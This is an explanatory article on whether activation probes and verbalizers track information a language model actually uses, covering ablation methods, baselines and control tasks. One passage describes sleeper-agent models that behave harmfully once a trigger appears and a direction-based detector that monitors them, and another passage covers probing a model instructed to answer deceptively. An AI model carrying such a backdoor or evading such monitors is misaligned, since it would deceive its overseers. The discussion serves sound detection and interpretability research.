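# Testing whether activation readouts track information a model uses: removed inputs and distribution shift

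## What a readout is, and three claims made from it

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of intermediate calculations. Researchers train a readout to inspect those calculations and report, for instance, whether a sentence is in the past tense or whether the model is about to give a false answer. Readouts are a standard tool for studying language models. Developers also want to use them as monitors, because a model's internal state might reveal a problem before any text appears.

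Readout results are hard to interpret. A readout can be very accurate about a fact that the network never uses. It can also get the right answer by detecting something that is only correlated with the fact.

### Activations, probes and verbalizers

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it computes a vector called the activation, which in a large model is a list of several thousand numbers. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, each layer adds its result to a running total called the residual stream, and readouts commonly use activations from this stream.

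Consider an invented prompt: "The key is in the red box. Anna wants the key. Should she open the red box or the blue box?" Someone could write a few thousand prompts of this kind, half with the key in the red box and half with it in the blue one, run the model on all of them, and save the activation h at the last token of each. The label z is 1 for red and 0 for blue. A linear probe then computes

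p(z = 1 | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

where w is a vector of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b to make the average cross-entropy loss, −[z log p + (1 − z) log(1 − p)], as small as possible. The language model itself stays fixed throughout. In geometric terms w is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far along that direction h lies. The researcher then scores the probe on prompts that played no part in its training.

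Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the method as a way to see what individual layers contribute, and observed that classes became easier to separate linearly at deeper layers. One baseline in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) is a mean-pooled probe, which scores every token position and averages the results. Other probes contain a small neural network and may have learned the task by themselves, so researchers check for this with control tasks, in which the labels are arbitrary. In the notation of *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2022), the original model maps x to y, and the probe maps the model's representation of x to a label z. The researcher chooses z whatever the probe's design, so z may not matter for y.

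A verbalizer is a language model that receives another model's activations in place of part of its ordinary input, then describes them or answers a question about them in words. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, covers two such methods. Patchscopes uses a language model as it stands, and LatentQA fine-tunes one for the task. With the box prompt, one could give the verbalizer the saved activation and ask where the key is. A verbalizer can take any question, whereas a probe needs new training for each label. But a verbalizer can also draw on what it learned about language and the world in its own training, so a sensible answer may be partly a guess.

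### What the scores measure

Accuracy is the share of examples the probe labels correctly at a fixed threshold, usually p = 0.5. It means little without a comparison, because if the key is in the red box in 90% of the prompts, a probe that always outputs "red" is 90% accurate. AUROC, which needs no threshold, is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking.

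Accuracy can fall while AUROC stays the same. Suppose a probe scores three red prompts 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three blue prompts 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. At a threshold of 0.5 it classifies four of the six correctly, an accuracy of 0.67. It ranks eight of the nine possible red-blue pairs correctly, an AUROC of 0.89. If a change in prompt style halved every score, all six would fall below the threshold and accuracy would drop to 0.5, but AUROC would still be 0.89 because the order would not change. A probe with an excellent AUROC may therefore be useless at its existing threshold, and poor accuracy on unfamiliar inputs may only mean that the probe needs a new threshold.

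### Three claims

Suppose the box probe reaches 98% accuracy on new prompts. People draw different conclusions from such a result, and each conclusion needs different evidence.

1. The location of the key is decodable. Some trained readout recovers it from the activations. The 98% supports this directly, for prompts like those in the test.
2. The readout depends on the sentence "The key is in the red box." If someone deletes that sentence, the probe should fall to chance, and if someone changes "red" to "blue", its report should change too. The 98% leaves this open, because the prompts may give the answer away somewhere else. Perhaps their author put Anna in all the red-box stories and Tom in all the blue ones.
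3. The model uses the location of the key to produce its answer. If someone changes that information inside the network and leaves the text alone, the answer should change.

Deleting a sentence tests how the text affects the readout, which is separate from how the model produces its answer. The probe's output could track every edit to the key sentence even if the model just chose whichever box the question mentions first.

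To test whether a model uses information, researchers have to intervene on its activations. Barez and colleagues describe one method, activation patching. In the box example, an experimenter would run the blue prompt, save the component of its activation along the probe's direction, then run the red prompt and substitute the saved component for the original one. If the answer changes from "red" to "blue", the information is enough to change the output, and the model uses what the probe found. If the answer doesn't change, that may only mean that the experimenter patched the wrong layer or position. The alternative is erasure, which removes the information and checks whether performance suffers, to test whether the model needs it.

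According to the survey, probes can establish that information is present, help compare layers and suggest hypotheses to test, but they are not evidence of causal relevance. The survey also argues that low probe accuracy does not show that the information is missing, since another readout might find it.

For some purposes decodability is enough. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues built a detector for "sleeper agents", models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the input and harmfully afterwards. Barez and colleagues describe the detector as a single direction, the difference between the model's average activations on two sets of short prompts. For example, the prompts in both sets could ask whether the assistant was doing something dangerous, with the answer "yes" in one set and "no" in the other. The detector picked out triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 99%, though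 those prompts contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. Such a detector can flag harmful behaviour without anyone knowing what part the direction plays in the model's computation. It does have to keep working on inputs unlike those in the test, and a high AUROC alone does not guarantee that.

### Harding's account of representation

Philosophers of cognitive science have long distinguished carrying information from representing. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, applies this distinction to language models and turns it into experiments. On this account, a pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the activations could in principle misrepresent the property.

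Harding tests for information with probes. The quantity of interest is the mutual information between label and activation,

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the label beforehand and H(Z | h) is what remains once the activation is known. A probe's expected cross-entropy loss can never be lower than H(Z | h), so a good probe puts a floor under the mutual information. With red and blue equally common, H(Z) is 1 bit, and a probe with an expected loss of 0.1 bits guarantees that the activations carry at least 0.9 bits about the key.

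To test whether a model uses a property, an experimenter edits the activation so that probes for the property become less certain, then checks whether the model's output gets worse. The edit must meet two conditions. First, it must make every successful probe less certain if that probe could plausibly stand in for the way later layers read the information, because otherwise the model could still read it by another route. Second, it must leave probes for other properties almost undisturbed. Harding illustrates the second condition with a model that must choose between "waves" and "wave" in a sentence about a man with some children. If an edit meant to remove the number of the nouns leaves the model undecided, that would suggest the model used number, unless the edit also scrambled the model's parse of the sentence.

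The possibility of error matters because explanations of a model's failures depend on it. Suppose a model judges "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical, and someone suggests that it took "waltzes" for a verb. Harding's test pushes the activation towards "noun", again leaving other properties alone, and checks whether the judgment improves. If it does, the activation had misrepresented the word. The equivalent in the box example is a model that reads "red", answers "blue", and answers correctly once an experimenter corrects the stored location.

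Sources disagree about whether a theory of representation needs this last criterion. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) matches its own requirements of accuracy and use to Harding's information and use, and calls misrepresentation redundant for its purposes. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, lists four conditions, none of which mentions error: the state carries information about a feature, the system can exploit it, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Yetman also objects to tying representation to success. A traveller who holds a map upside down gets lost reliably, and does so because of what the map contains. This objection seems right, and it suggests a broader test than Harding's, in which the output should change to fit the content of the edit,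 whether or not it becomes worse.

The disagreement doesn't affect the information and use criteria, which correspond to decodability and use in the box example. Harding has no separate criterion for which part of the text the information came from, so dependence on a particular piece of the input needs separate tests.

### An early demonstration

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021) showed in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* that information can be decoded from a model's activations without the model using it, an old finding by this field's standards. They tested sentence encoders that predate today's large models, including one that added up word vectors and several versions of a recurrent network called a BiLSTM, but no transformers.

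They trained a network on a task for which a chosen property could not help, then probed for that property anyway. The task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. From a collection of 392,702 training pairs, they kept the 69,652 in which the main verb of both sentences was in the past tense. Because tense never varied, it could not help distinguish the answers. For comparison, they trained the same architectures on an equally large sample of the full collection, where tense did vary. They then froze all the encoders and trained probes on separate sentences to tell past tense from present. They did the same for the grammatical number of subjects and objects.

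Probes predicted tense almost as accurately from encoders trained only on the past tense as from encoders trained on mixed tenses. For the BiLSTM that summarises a sentence by its last state, accuracy was 78.4% with past-tense training and 80.4% with mixed-tense training, against a chance level of 50%. For the BiLSTM that averages its states, the figures were 82.8% and 82.9%.

Part of the explanation is that the encoders started from word vectors trained earlier on other text, and those vectors already contained information about tense. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, tense accuracy for the last-state BiLSTM, trained this time on the full collection, fell from 74.6% to 63.0%. A probe on a trained network therefore measures everything that went into the network, including training for some other purpose. The pretrained vectors were not the full explanation,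 though, because with random starting vectors the past-tense-only encoder still gave 62.9% and its counterpart 63.9%, both above chance.

The rules used to sort sentences by tense agreed with the standard tense labels only about 89% of the time, so some present-tense sentences may have slipped in. A synthetic experiment avoids this problem. Its "sentences" were strings of the letters a and b, and the task was to decide whether two strings began with the same letter. The researchers inserted a c at a random place in a randomly chosen half of the strings. The c did not affect the answer, but a probe identified the strings containing it with accuracy well above chance. As the encoder shrank from 600 units to 10, the probe's accuracy fell while performance on the main task stayed steady.

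This suggests why useless information survives. An encoder builds its vector from the input and is trained to get the task right. If the vector has spare capacity, this training doesn't push the encoder to discard information the task doesn't need. Transformers have plenty of spare capacity, and the residual stream copies information forward from layer to layer whether or not any later layer reads it.

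### Two ways a high score misleads

The readout may rely on a feature that is merely correlated with the property. If Anna appears only in the red-box prompts, a probe can learn to detect Anna and score just as high on new prompts from the same author. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) repeats Belinkov's warning that probe results are sensitive to dataset artefacts. It also describes a partial remedy from Hewitt and colleagues, conditional probing, which compares how well one can decode a property from the activation alone and from the activation together with a control variable, such as the identity of the word. This helps when someone has thought of the correlated feature. The sleeper-agent detector is a harder case, because its makers attributed its success to a distance between triggered and untriggered activations so large that many directions separate them. An AUROC above 99% is therefore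 no evidence that the direction represents danger, regardless of the subject of the prompts used to derive it.

The activations may also carry information that the model doesn't use. Yetman's map of Toronto carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but people don't use that information to navigate. In the box example, the key's location could remain perfectly decodable if the question were how many boxes there are, even though the model doesn't need the location to answer.

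*Encoded Early, Used Late* (Okamoto and Sarti, 2026) studies Llama-3.3-70B, an 80-layer language model. The model played both sides of 28 research-planning dialogues between characters at four levels of expertise, which the characters never stated. A probe at layer 8 recovered the partner's level with 79% accuracy, where chance is 25%. The experimenters then took pairs of dialogues that differed in one speaker's expertise, added the difference between their activations at a given layer, and measured how much of it reached a readout at the last layer, on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 1 (all of it). The effect was 0.01 at layer 8 and 0.86 at layer 36. The layer 36 result is less surprising, because adding the whole difference amounts to swapping in the other dialogue's activation, which is bound to affect a readout close by. The layer 8 result is more informative, because a probe could easily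 read the expertise level there, yet adding the difference at that layer had almost no effect on the final readout. The evidence covers one model and a small synthetic corpus, and it doesn't rule out that the model uses the information at later layers.

A probe can also combine components that affect the model's output with components that don't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B, which was instructed to answer deceptively, and split the activations into thousands of components. Of the 100 components most aligned with the probe, only 12 were also among the 100 to which the model's true-or-false output was most sensitive. Removing shared components flipped up to 27% of answers, against 6% for components in only the probe's top 100 and 1% for random ones. Some of that gap follows from the selection, since the shared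 components were chosen partly for their influence on the output. The gap also narrowed, to 12% against 8.5%, when the researchers chose components on one half of the data and tested them on the other.

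## Choosing what to remove from the input

To test whether the box probe depends on the sentence "The key is in the red box", an experimenter edits that sentence and applies the probe again. The experimenter first has to find every passage that states or implies the fact. "Red" occurs twice in the prompt, but only the first occurrence gives the answer, because the question at the end names both colours. A longer story might repeat the fact ("Anna heard the key rattle in the red box"), and cutting one sentence would then leave the answer in the text. After finding all such passages, the experimenter can delete, mask, blank or replace the words.

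### Four kinds of edit

Deleting the sentence removes it completely, but also shortens the prompt, moves every later token to an earlier position and puts words next to each other that were apart. The model gets little sign that anything is missing. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 language models a document and a copy with some lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. The best model averaged 71.2% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed lines and false alarms. Marking each gap with a placeholder raised scores by 35.7% on average. Fu and colleagues suspect that attention, the mechanism by which a transformer moves information between tokens, cannot act on a gap because it contains no token. Newer models may well do better. Deletion suits cases where the sentence is self-contained and the experimenter wants a prompt that never mentioned the fact.

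Masking leaves the words in the prompt, so later tokens keep their positions, but it stops every other position from attending to them. The masked words still have their own activations, so a mean-pooled probe has to skip those positions or it will read the masked information directly from them. Masking requires access to the network's internals, and it is useful when deleting the words would break the sentence or when word positions matter.

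Blanking replaces the removed content with something meant to be neutral, such as an underscore in a text or a black patch in an image. *LEX-EC* (2026), a method for auditing language models that infer personality from writing, uses an underscore because a substitute word could add its own associations, while deletion would bring together words that were originally apart. It also collapses runs of placeholders into one. This precaution makes sense in the box example too, where one underscore per letter would reveal the answer (three for "red", four for "blue"). Blanking is suitable when the model should be able to detect that something is missing. However, the network still has to process the placeholder, which may not have a neutral effect.

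Replacing "red" with "blue" removes the old value by stating a new one. The prompt stays grammatical and looks like any other, so this edit usually causes the least distribution shift. It also lets us test a specific prediction, that the probe will now output blue. But it can't show what the readout does when the input doesn't contain the fact, and it only works for properties with clear alternatives. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, point out that such counterfactual pairs take human ingenuity to build for each new task, and that some tasks may have no suitable pair. For example, a speaker's expertise can show in every sentence of a dialogue, so swapping one word may not change it.

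Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) compared how five removal methods affect a model's accuracy in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They trained BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models, on two text-classification tasks, then removed the same random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens with each method, so that any difference in accuracy came from the method. Masking attention and inserting the models' special mask token preserved accuracy best. Deletion was up to 4.7 points worse than masking attention, and setting the word vectors to zero was up to 10.5 points worse than the mask token. The most natural-looking method, which averages the model's predictions over plausible substitute words, was regularly more than 10 points behind the best. This ranking may not carry over to current chat models, because BERT and RoBERTa learned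 language by guessing the words behind mask tokens and so had seen that token often in training.

### Deletion and spoofing

An edit can hurt performance for two reasons, which Li and Janson call deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss, through any kind of edit, of information the network would have used. Spoofing is the insertion of misleading information. It can make the network process the input as if it were a different one or, if the new information contradicts the rest of the input, in a way it never processed any training input.

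They illustrate the difference with a classifier that has two possible inputs, gives each its correct label with probability 1, and relies on a single internal component to tell them apart. If the component's information is removed, the classifier can do no better than giving each label probability 0.5. The loss, measured by KL divergence (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another), is log 2, or about 0.69. If the experimenter instead inserts the component's value from the other input, the classifier becomes certain of the wrong label and the loss is infinite. Both interventions remove the original information, but the second loss is a poor measure of how much the classifier loses without it.

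Li and Janson found a large effect of spoofing when they replaced values inside a network. They tested GPT-2-small, an early language model, on sentences where it has to supply the correct one of two names. For each component, they found the constant that did the least damage when it replaced the component's value. For the median component, this constant did 11.1% as much damage as a zero, 17.7% as much as a value from another random prompt, and 33.0% as much as the average value. None of these replacements carries information about the current prompt, so the extra damage must come from spoofing. The proportions could be quite different for edits to text. Still, neither zero nor the average was a neutral replacement in this experiment, though both look neutral.

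Text edits raise the same problem because the network may not have been trained on anything like the edited prompt. Hase and colleagues give the example of a BERT model trained to rate the sentiment of single words. Replacing the word with the mask token makes every input identical, and the training data contained no such input. The model still outputs a rating, which depends largely on its random starting weights and training settings.

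The effect on predictions can be systematic. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan that an image classifier correctly labels "tumor". When they black out irrelevant parts of the scan, the label changes to "healthy", though the tumour is still in full view. The usual measure of this bias compares how often the model predicts each class before and after the edit:

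bias = Σ q_k log₂(q_k / p_k)

where p_k is the share of unedited inputs that the model assigns to class k, and q_k is the share after editing. Suppose a model answers "red" and "blue" equally often on the original box prompts, but answers "blue" on 90% of the prompts with a blank. The bias is then 0.53 bits. Accuracy wouldn't reveal this, because on a balanced set a model that always answers "blue" scores 50%, the same as one that guesses at random.

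Sridhar and colleagues found that the bias grows with the share of the input removed, which is a reason to remove as little as possible. They also largely corrected the bias by passing the model's outputs through a linear map with an offset, fitted so that predictions on edited inputs matched those on the originals. In the box example, this kind of map could restore the balance between red and blue but not the missing fact.

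Hase and colleagues discuss an argument by Hooker and colleagues that when accuracy drops after an input is edited, one cannot tell whether the cause is lost information or the unfamiliar input. Hase and colleagues answer that for a single trained model, the edit undoubtedly caused the drop. The problem, they say, is that people take the result to reflect what the model learned from data. Readouts add a further complication because the probe is trained as well as the network. The network may still work well when the input contains an underscore, while the probe fails on the slightly different activations. One remedy is to train on ablated inputs. A check that requires less work is to measure how much damage an irrelevant edit of the same kind does.

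### Pairing target edits with nuisance edits

A target edit changes the fact that the readout should report, while a nuisance edit changes only other parts of the input. Each target edit should have a matching nuisance edit of the same kind and about the same size. If the target edit swaps "red" for "blue", the nuisance edit could swap "Anna" for "Tom". If the target edit blanks the sentence that states the fact, the nuisance edit could blank an equally long sentence about the weather. If accuracy falls by 45 points after the target edit and by 20 after the nuisance edit, much of the 45-point fall may have nothing to do with the fact.

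Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan (2026) used such pairs to compute a nuisance-to-signal ratio in *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models*. Their synthetic images contain one small target, a circle or triangle in one of three colours, among 10 to 50 other objects. The readout's task is to classify the target by colour and shape, which gives six classes. A target edit swaps the target's colour or shape with that of another object, so the image still contains the same colours and shapes overall. A nuisance edit keeps the target and redraws the other objects.

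A frozen image model turns each picture into 729 patches with one activation each, and the readout combines these into a single vector r, which goes to a small classifier. After putting each of the d coordinates of r on a common scale, the researchers compute

signal S = average of ‖r(edited) − r(original)‖² / d over target edits

nuisance N = average variance of a coordinate of r within a group of images that share a target

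and the ratio is N / S, with a tiny constant added to S to avoid division by zero. A low value means that the vector changes with the target and stays fairly still otherwise.

When the readout averaged all the patches, the ratio rose from about 7 in the least crowded images to 15 in the most crowded. With a "foveated" readout, which learns to put most of its weight on a few patches, the ratio stayed near 0.3. The difference comes mostly from the averaging. If a target edit changes 4 of the 729 patches, the average moves by only 4/729, or about half a per cent, of the typical change in those patches, and every redrawn object elsewhere also moves it. A mean-pooled probe on a long prompt could dilute a one-word edit in the same way, though the edit may also change a language model's activations at later tokens.

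Ordinary accuracy would have hidden much of the problem. Both readouts were close to perfect when the target appeared alone. With 10 to 19 other objects, the averaging readout still classified 65.7% of images correctly, against 16.7% by chance, apparently by relying on how many objects of each colour and shape the scene contained. Michalkiewicz and colleagues then counted a success only if the readout was right on both an image and the version with an edited target. By that measure, averaging scored 3.5% over all levels of crowding, barely above the 2.8% expected by chance, while the foveated readout scored 93.5%.

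Michalkiewicz and colleagues treat a ratio above 1 as a sign that nuisance outweighs signal. But N is a variance and S is a squared difference, and the average squared difference between two independent draws from one distribution is twice the variance. If a target edit moved the vector exactly as far as redrawing the background, the ratio would be 0.5, so the foveated readout's 0.3 is less reassuring than it looks. The ratio also depends on the sizes of the edits, and here the nuisance edits redrew dozens of objects while the target edits altered only a few. It also weighs all directions in the vector equally, whereas a linear probe uses only one. For a probe like the box probe, it would make more sense to compute the ratio on the score w · h alone.

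### Which label to score against

After removing the key's location from a prompt, the experimenter has to choose among three reasonable definitions of a correct report.

When an edit removes the word "red" from a prompt, scoring the readout against the original label, "red", tests whether the readout can still recover the colour from the rest of the prompt. A score above chance means that it can. If the edit instead replaces "red" with another colour, the correct label is the new colour, and a readout that still reports "red" does not reflect the edit.

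Scoring against the label "absent" tests whether the readout detects that the input doesn't give the key's color. This matters for a monitor, since a confident "red" about a key nobody mentioned would mislead its users. A red-or-blue probe cannot output "absent", so the experimenter must add a third class or adopt a rule, such as counting a probability between 0.4 and 0.6 as "absent". If underscores mark the removed text, a three-class probe could score well just by detecting them. To rule this out, the experimenter should include some prompts that keep the sentence about the key and have a blank elsewhere.

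The third option is the model's new answer. When asked which box to open, the model may choose blue even though the text no longer says anything about it, and a readout meant to predict the model's behaviour should then report blue. The same choice arises when someone blanks a whole image and asks a model about it. Li and Janson make a related choice when they score a damaged model against the intact model's predictions instead of the true labels. They imagine a model that computes a good answer and then adds noise, which changes its predictions without making them better or worse on average. Removing that noise would count as damage under their scoring, even though the model would do no worse on the true labels.

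### A constructed example

This example uses invented numbers to show how these choices interact. The key is in the red box in 500 of 1,000 box prompts and in the blue box in the other 500, and z is the stated colour. Each prompt also opens in a kitchen or a garage, and this setting is the topic cue c. The setting is a kitchen in 450 of the red prompts and a garage in 450 of the blue ones, so c agrees with z in 90% of the set.

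The model answers from z. One probe reads only z, and another reads only c and outputs "red" for every kitchen. A third adds z and c, with twice as much weight on z. Suppose the model and the single-cue probes always output "blue" when the cue they use is missing. The last column below gives accuracy against the new colour, and the other columns give accuracy against the original colour.

| | Original prompts | z blanked | c blanked | z swapped |
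|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe reading z | 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Probe reading c | 90% | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| Probe reading both | 100% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Model answering from z | 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

The probe that reads c is fairly accurate on the original prompts. Blanking z doesn't change its accuracy, while the model's falls to chance. But the probe that reads both cues also stays at 90%, even though it follows z whenever z is present. A readout that stays above chance after blanking therefore has another source, but it may also depend on the edited sentence. Swapping the colour distinguishes the two cases, because the combined probe is then 100% accurate and the probe that reads c is 10% accurate. If success requires a correct report both before and after the swap, the probe that reads c scores zero, since it gives the same report each time.

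The scores also depend on the choice of label. With z blanked, all three probes score 0% when the label is "absent", because none of them can output it. When the label is the model's new answer, which is always "blue", the probe reading c scores 50% and the probe reading z scores 100%. The probe reading z gets 100% only because it and the model happen to have the same default, and it would have scored 0% if it had defaulted to red.

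Now leave z and c alone and make a harmless formatting edit, such as putting each sentence on its own line. Suppose this adds the same vector d to every activation. The probe's score before conversion to a probability becomes

w · (h + d) + b = (w · h + b) + w · d

so every score moves by the same amount. If the probe reading z gave +3 to red prompts and −3 to blue ones, and w · d is 5, the new scores are 8 and 2. Both are above the threshold of 0, so the probe reports red every time and its accuracy falls to 50%, exactly as when z was blank. The AUROC is still 1, because every red prompt outranks every blue one, and moving the threshold to 5 restores perfect accuracy. With z blanked, all the scores would be equal and the AUROC would be 0.5.

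A real change of style can weaken a probe's ability to rank answers as well as shift its scores. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) used a language model to rewrite 500 medical exam questions, each with one right and one wrong answer, as textbook prose, a patient's wording, a clinical note and casual chat. For each of four language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, they trained probes on the textbook versions to tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUROC was 0.775 on new textbook questions and about 0.10 lower in the other styles. For one model, the best threshold ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the style, though part of that variation may be noise because each style had only 200 test items. The drop in AUROC doesn't depend on any threshold, but its size varied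 between 0.08 and 0.16 with the rule for choosing the layer.

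## Comparing the readout with what the text alone gives away

Before editing any prompt, an experimenter should test how well a classifier can predict the label from the text alone. The network computes its activations from the text, so any fact about the text that a probe recovers was already present in it. If a simple classifier on the words does as well as the probe, the probe's accuracy is little evidence that the network inferred anything from the text. This check takes little effort and also shows which cues to remove later.

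The box prompts fail this check because a program that counts words gets every one right. "Red" occurs twice when the key is in the red box and once when it is in the blue one. Adding a second object removes the cue, as in "The key is in the red box. The coin is in the blue box." Swapping the two colours then leaves the word counts unchanged, so the word counter's accuracy falls to 50%. A probe that stays at 98% must be using something that depends on word order, such as which colour goes with which object.

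### Choosing a text-only baseline

The simplest baseline is a bag-of-words classifier, a logistic regression on how often each word occurs. A common variant, TF-IDF, gives more weight to words that are rare in the collection. An embedding classifier turns the text into a vector with a small, separate language model, then classifies the vector. The strongest baseline is a language model fine-tuned on the texts and labels. For probes that flag harmful prompts, the baseline can be a classifier on short word sequences. For verbalizers, it can be a language model that answers the same questions without the activations.

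The baseline should get the same text that the model had processed when the probe read its activations. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) distinguishes probes that read the activations before the model answers a question from probes that read them afterwards. A question-only predictor is a fair baseline for probes that read before the answer, but the baseline for probes that read after it should also get the answer.

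The choice of text baseline can determine whether activations appear more informative than the text. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) tested whether activations from the first 48 tokens of a 2.6-billion-parameter model's reasoning predict whether its final answer to a synthetic logic puzzle will be correct. Among answers that had not yet stated a conclusion, a probe on the activations reached an AUROC of 0.758. The probabilities the model assigned to its own words, a common measure of confidence, reached 0.515. The probe also clearly outperformed a TF-IDF classifier on the prompt and the same 48 tokens, which reached 0.641, but not DeBERTa, a language model that Kirin fine-tuned on the same text, which reached 0.770.

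Testing one strong reader isn't enough either, so it makes sense to try several and report the best result. A second fine-tuned model scored only 0.552, and DeBERTa's score fell to 0.523 when Kirin labelled each response by its first final answer instead of its last.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced control tasks to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model built from recurrent networks, to assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they drew a random tag for every word in the vocabulary, and the word kept that tag in every sentence. ELMo's training could not have prepared its activations for these tags, so a probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. The score is

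selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags and 71.2% of the random ones right, a gap (selectivity) of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5, so the hidden layer mostly helped it memorise the random tags. Shrinking that layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real tags by only 0.1 points.

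Selectivity also changed a comparison between layers. For linear probes, it was higher on ELMo's second layer (31.4) than on its first (26.0) or on an untrained network that received ELMo's word vectors (20.6). By accuracy alone, the second layer seems to have added almost nothing, because probes scored 96.6% on it, 97.2% on the first layer and 96.3% on the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the second layer makes it harder to identify the word, so a probe there has to rely more on what the network computed.

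Two papers criticise control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that they remove the ambiguity that makes tagging hard. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task gives it one random tag, so the best possible solution is to just memorise each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when a randomly initialised model replaced the trained one, so control-task accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe.

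Barez and colleagues still describe selectivity as a standard check and take a high value to mean that the representation genuinely encodes the property. This conclusion is too strong when the data contain a correlated cue, because a linear probe that detects Anna instead of the key could still be highly selective.

### Measuring information beyond a baseline

Subtracting the baseline's score from the probe's can mislead. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) gives a hypothetical example in which activations encode a word's part of speech only when the word alone doesn't determine it. Since ambiguous words are fairly rare, a probe on these activations would do worse than a baseline given only the word. The difference would be negative even though the activations contain the information the baseline lacks.

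Their solution is to give the baseline to both probes. One probe gets the baseline features b with zeros in place of the activation, and the other gets b and the activation h together. The difference in their losses estimates

I_V(h → z | b) = H_V(z | b) − H_V(z | b, h)

where V is a family of probes, such as all linear ones, and H_V is the lowest expected cross-entropy loss that any probe in the family can reach with the inputs listed after the bar. Suppose word counts alone leave 0.6 bits of uncertainty about the label, activations alone leave 0.7, and the two together leave 0.3. Simple subtraction gives −0.1 bits, while conditional probing gives 0.3.

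The result depends on V by design. An encrypted document has the same mutual information with its topic as the original, but a linear probe can read the topic only from the original. A network can therefore make information in the text more accessible, even though it cannot add any.

In ELMo, simple subtraction gave 0.20 bits of part-of-speech information for the first layer and 0.16 for the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the apparent loss between layers was information that the word vectors already supplied. In RoBERTa, part-of-speech information beyond the word vectors also lasted into deeper layers than simple subtraction had suggested.

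The method can fail if compression nearly removes the text features. In earlier versions of his experiment, Kirin joined 24,576 activation values to a few text features and compressed them together with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation. The text features kept almost no weight, 0.011% in one dataset, and the combined probe scored just like the probe on activations alone. Kirin now compresses only the activations and adds the text features afterwards.

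### Does the model know the answer?

Hallucination probes use a language model's activations to predict whether it will answer a question wrongly. Their developers hope the probes detect when the model lacks the knowledge, but a probe can score well by detecting which questions are harder for almost any model.

*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) describes several such shortcuts. Some come from faulty answer keys. One question in the ParaRel dataset asks which field Daniel Bernoulli worked in and accepts only "physics", so "mathematics" counts as a hallucination although he worked in both. A probe can then learn to predict an error whenever the question is about someone's field of work. Models are also more accurate on some subjects and forms of question than on others. On the Mintaka dataset, LLaMA-3-8B answered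 73% of yes-or-no questions correctly but only 40% of those with numerical answers.

Nobody can list every shortcut, so Seo and colleagues estimate their combined effect, which they call the Approximate Question-side Effect (AQE). They first record which questions LLaMA-3-8B answers correctly. Then they pass each question through sBERT, a sentence encoder with only 22.7 million parameters, and train a classifier on its output to predict whether LLaMA answered correctly. The classifier has the same design as the activation probe but gets no input from LLaMA. The AQE is the classifier's score, here an AUROC, and they subtract it from the activation probe's score to estimate the model's self-awareness.

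To control for subject, the researchers tested both classifiers on subjects that were absent from the training questions. The table shows the results for ParaRel and for Explain, which asks for a free-form description of a person, place or work.

| Dataset and test subjects | Activation probe | AQE | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, same subjects | 0.888 | 0.826 | 0.06 |
| ParaRel, new subjects | 0.703 | 0.576 | 0.13 |
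| Explain, same subjects | 0.847 | 0.694 | 0.15 |
| Explain, new subjects | 0.686 | 0.619 | 0.07 |

On ParaRel, then, the question alone could account for most of the probe's apparent skill, and much of that skill disappeared on new subjects. Seo and colleagues report that the difference grows once they control for shortcuts, which is true on ParaRel but not on Explain, where it shrinks by more than half. After these controls, a difference of 0.07 to 0.18 remained for the 8-billion-parameter model across the four datasets.

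That remainder is a doubtful measure of self-awareness. AQE relies on the simple subtraction that Hewitt and colleagues warn about, and AUROCs don't add up like quantities of information. LLaMA's activations also represent questions better than sBERT's output does. If they encode that a person is obscure and sBERT's output doesn't, the difference will include that fact about the question. Conditional probing would deal with the subtraction problem but not with this one.

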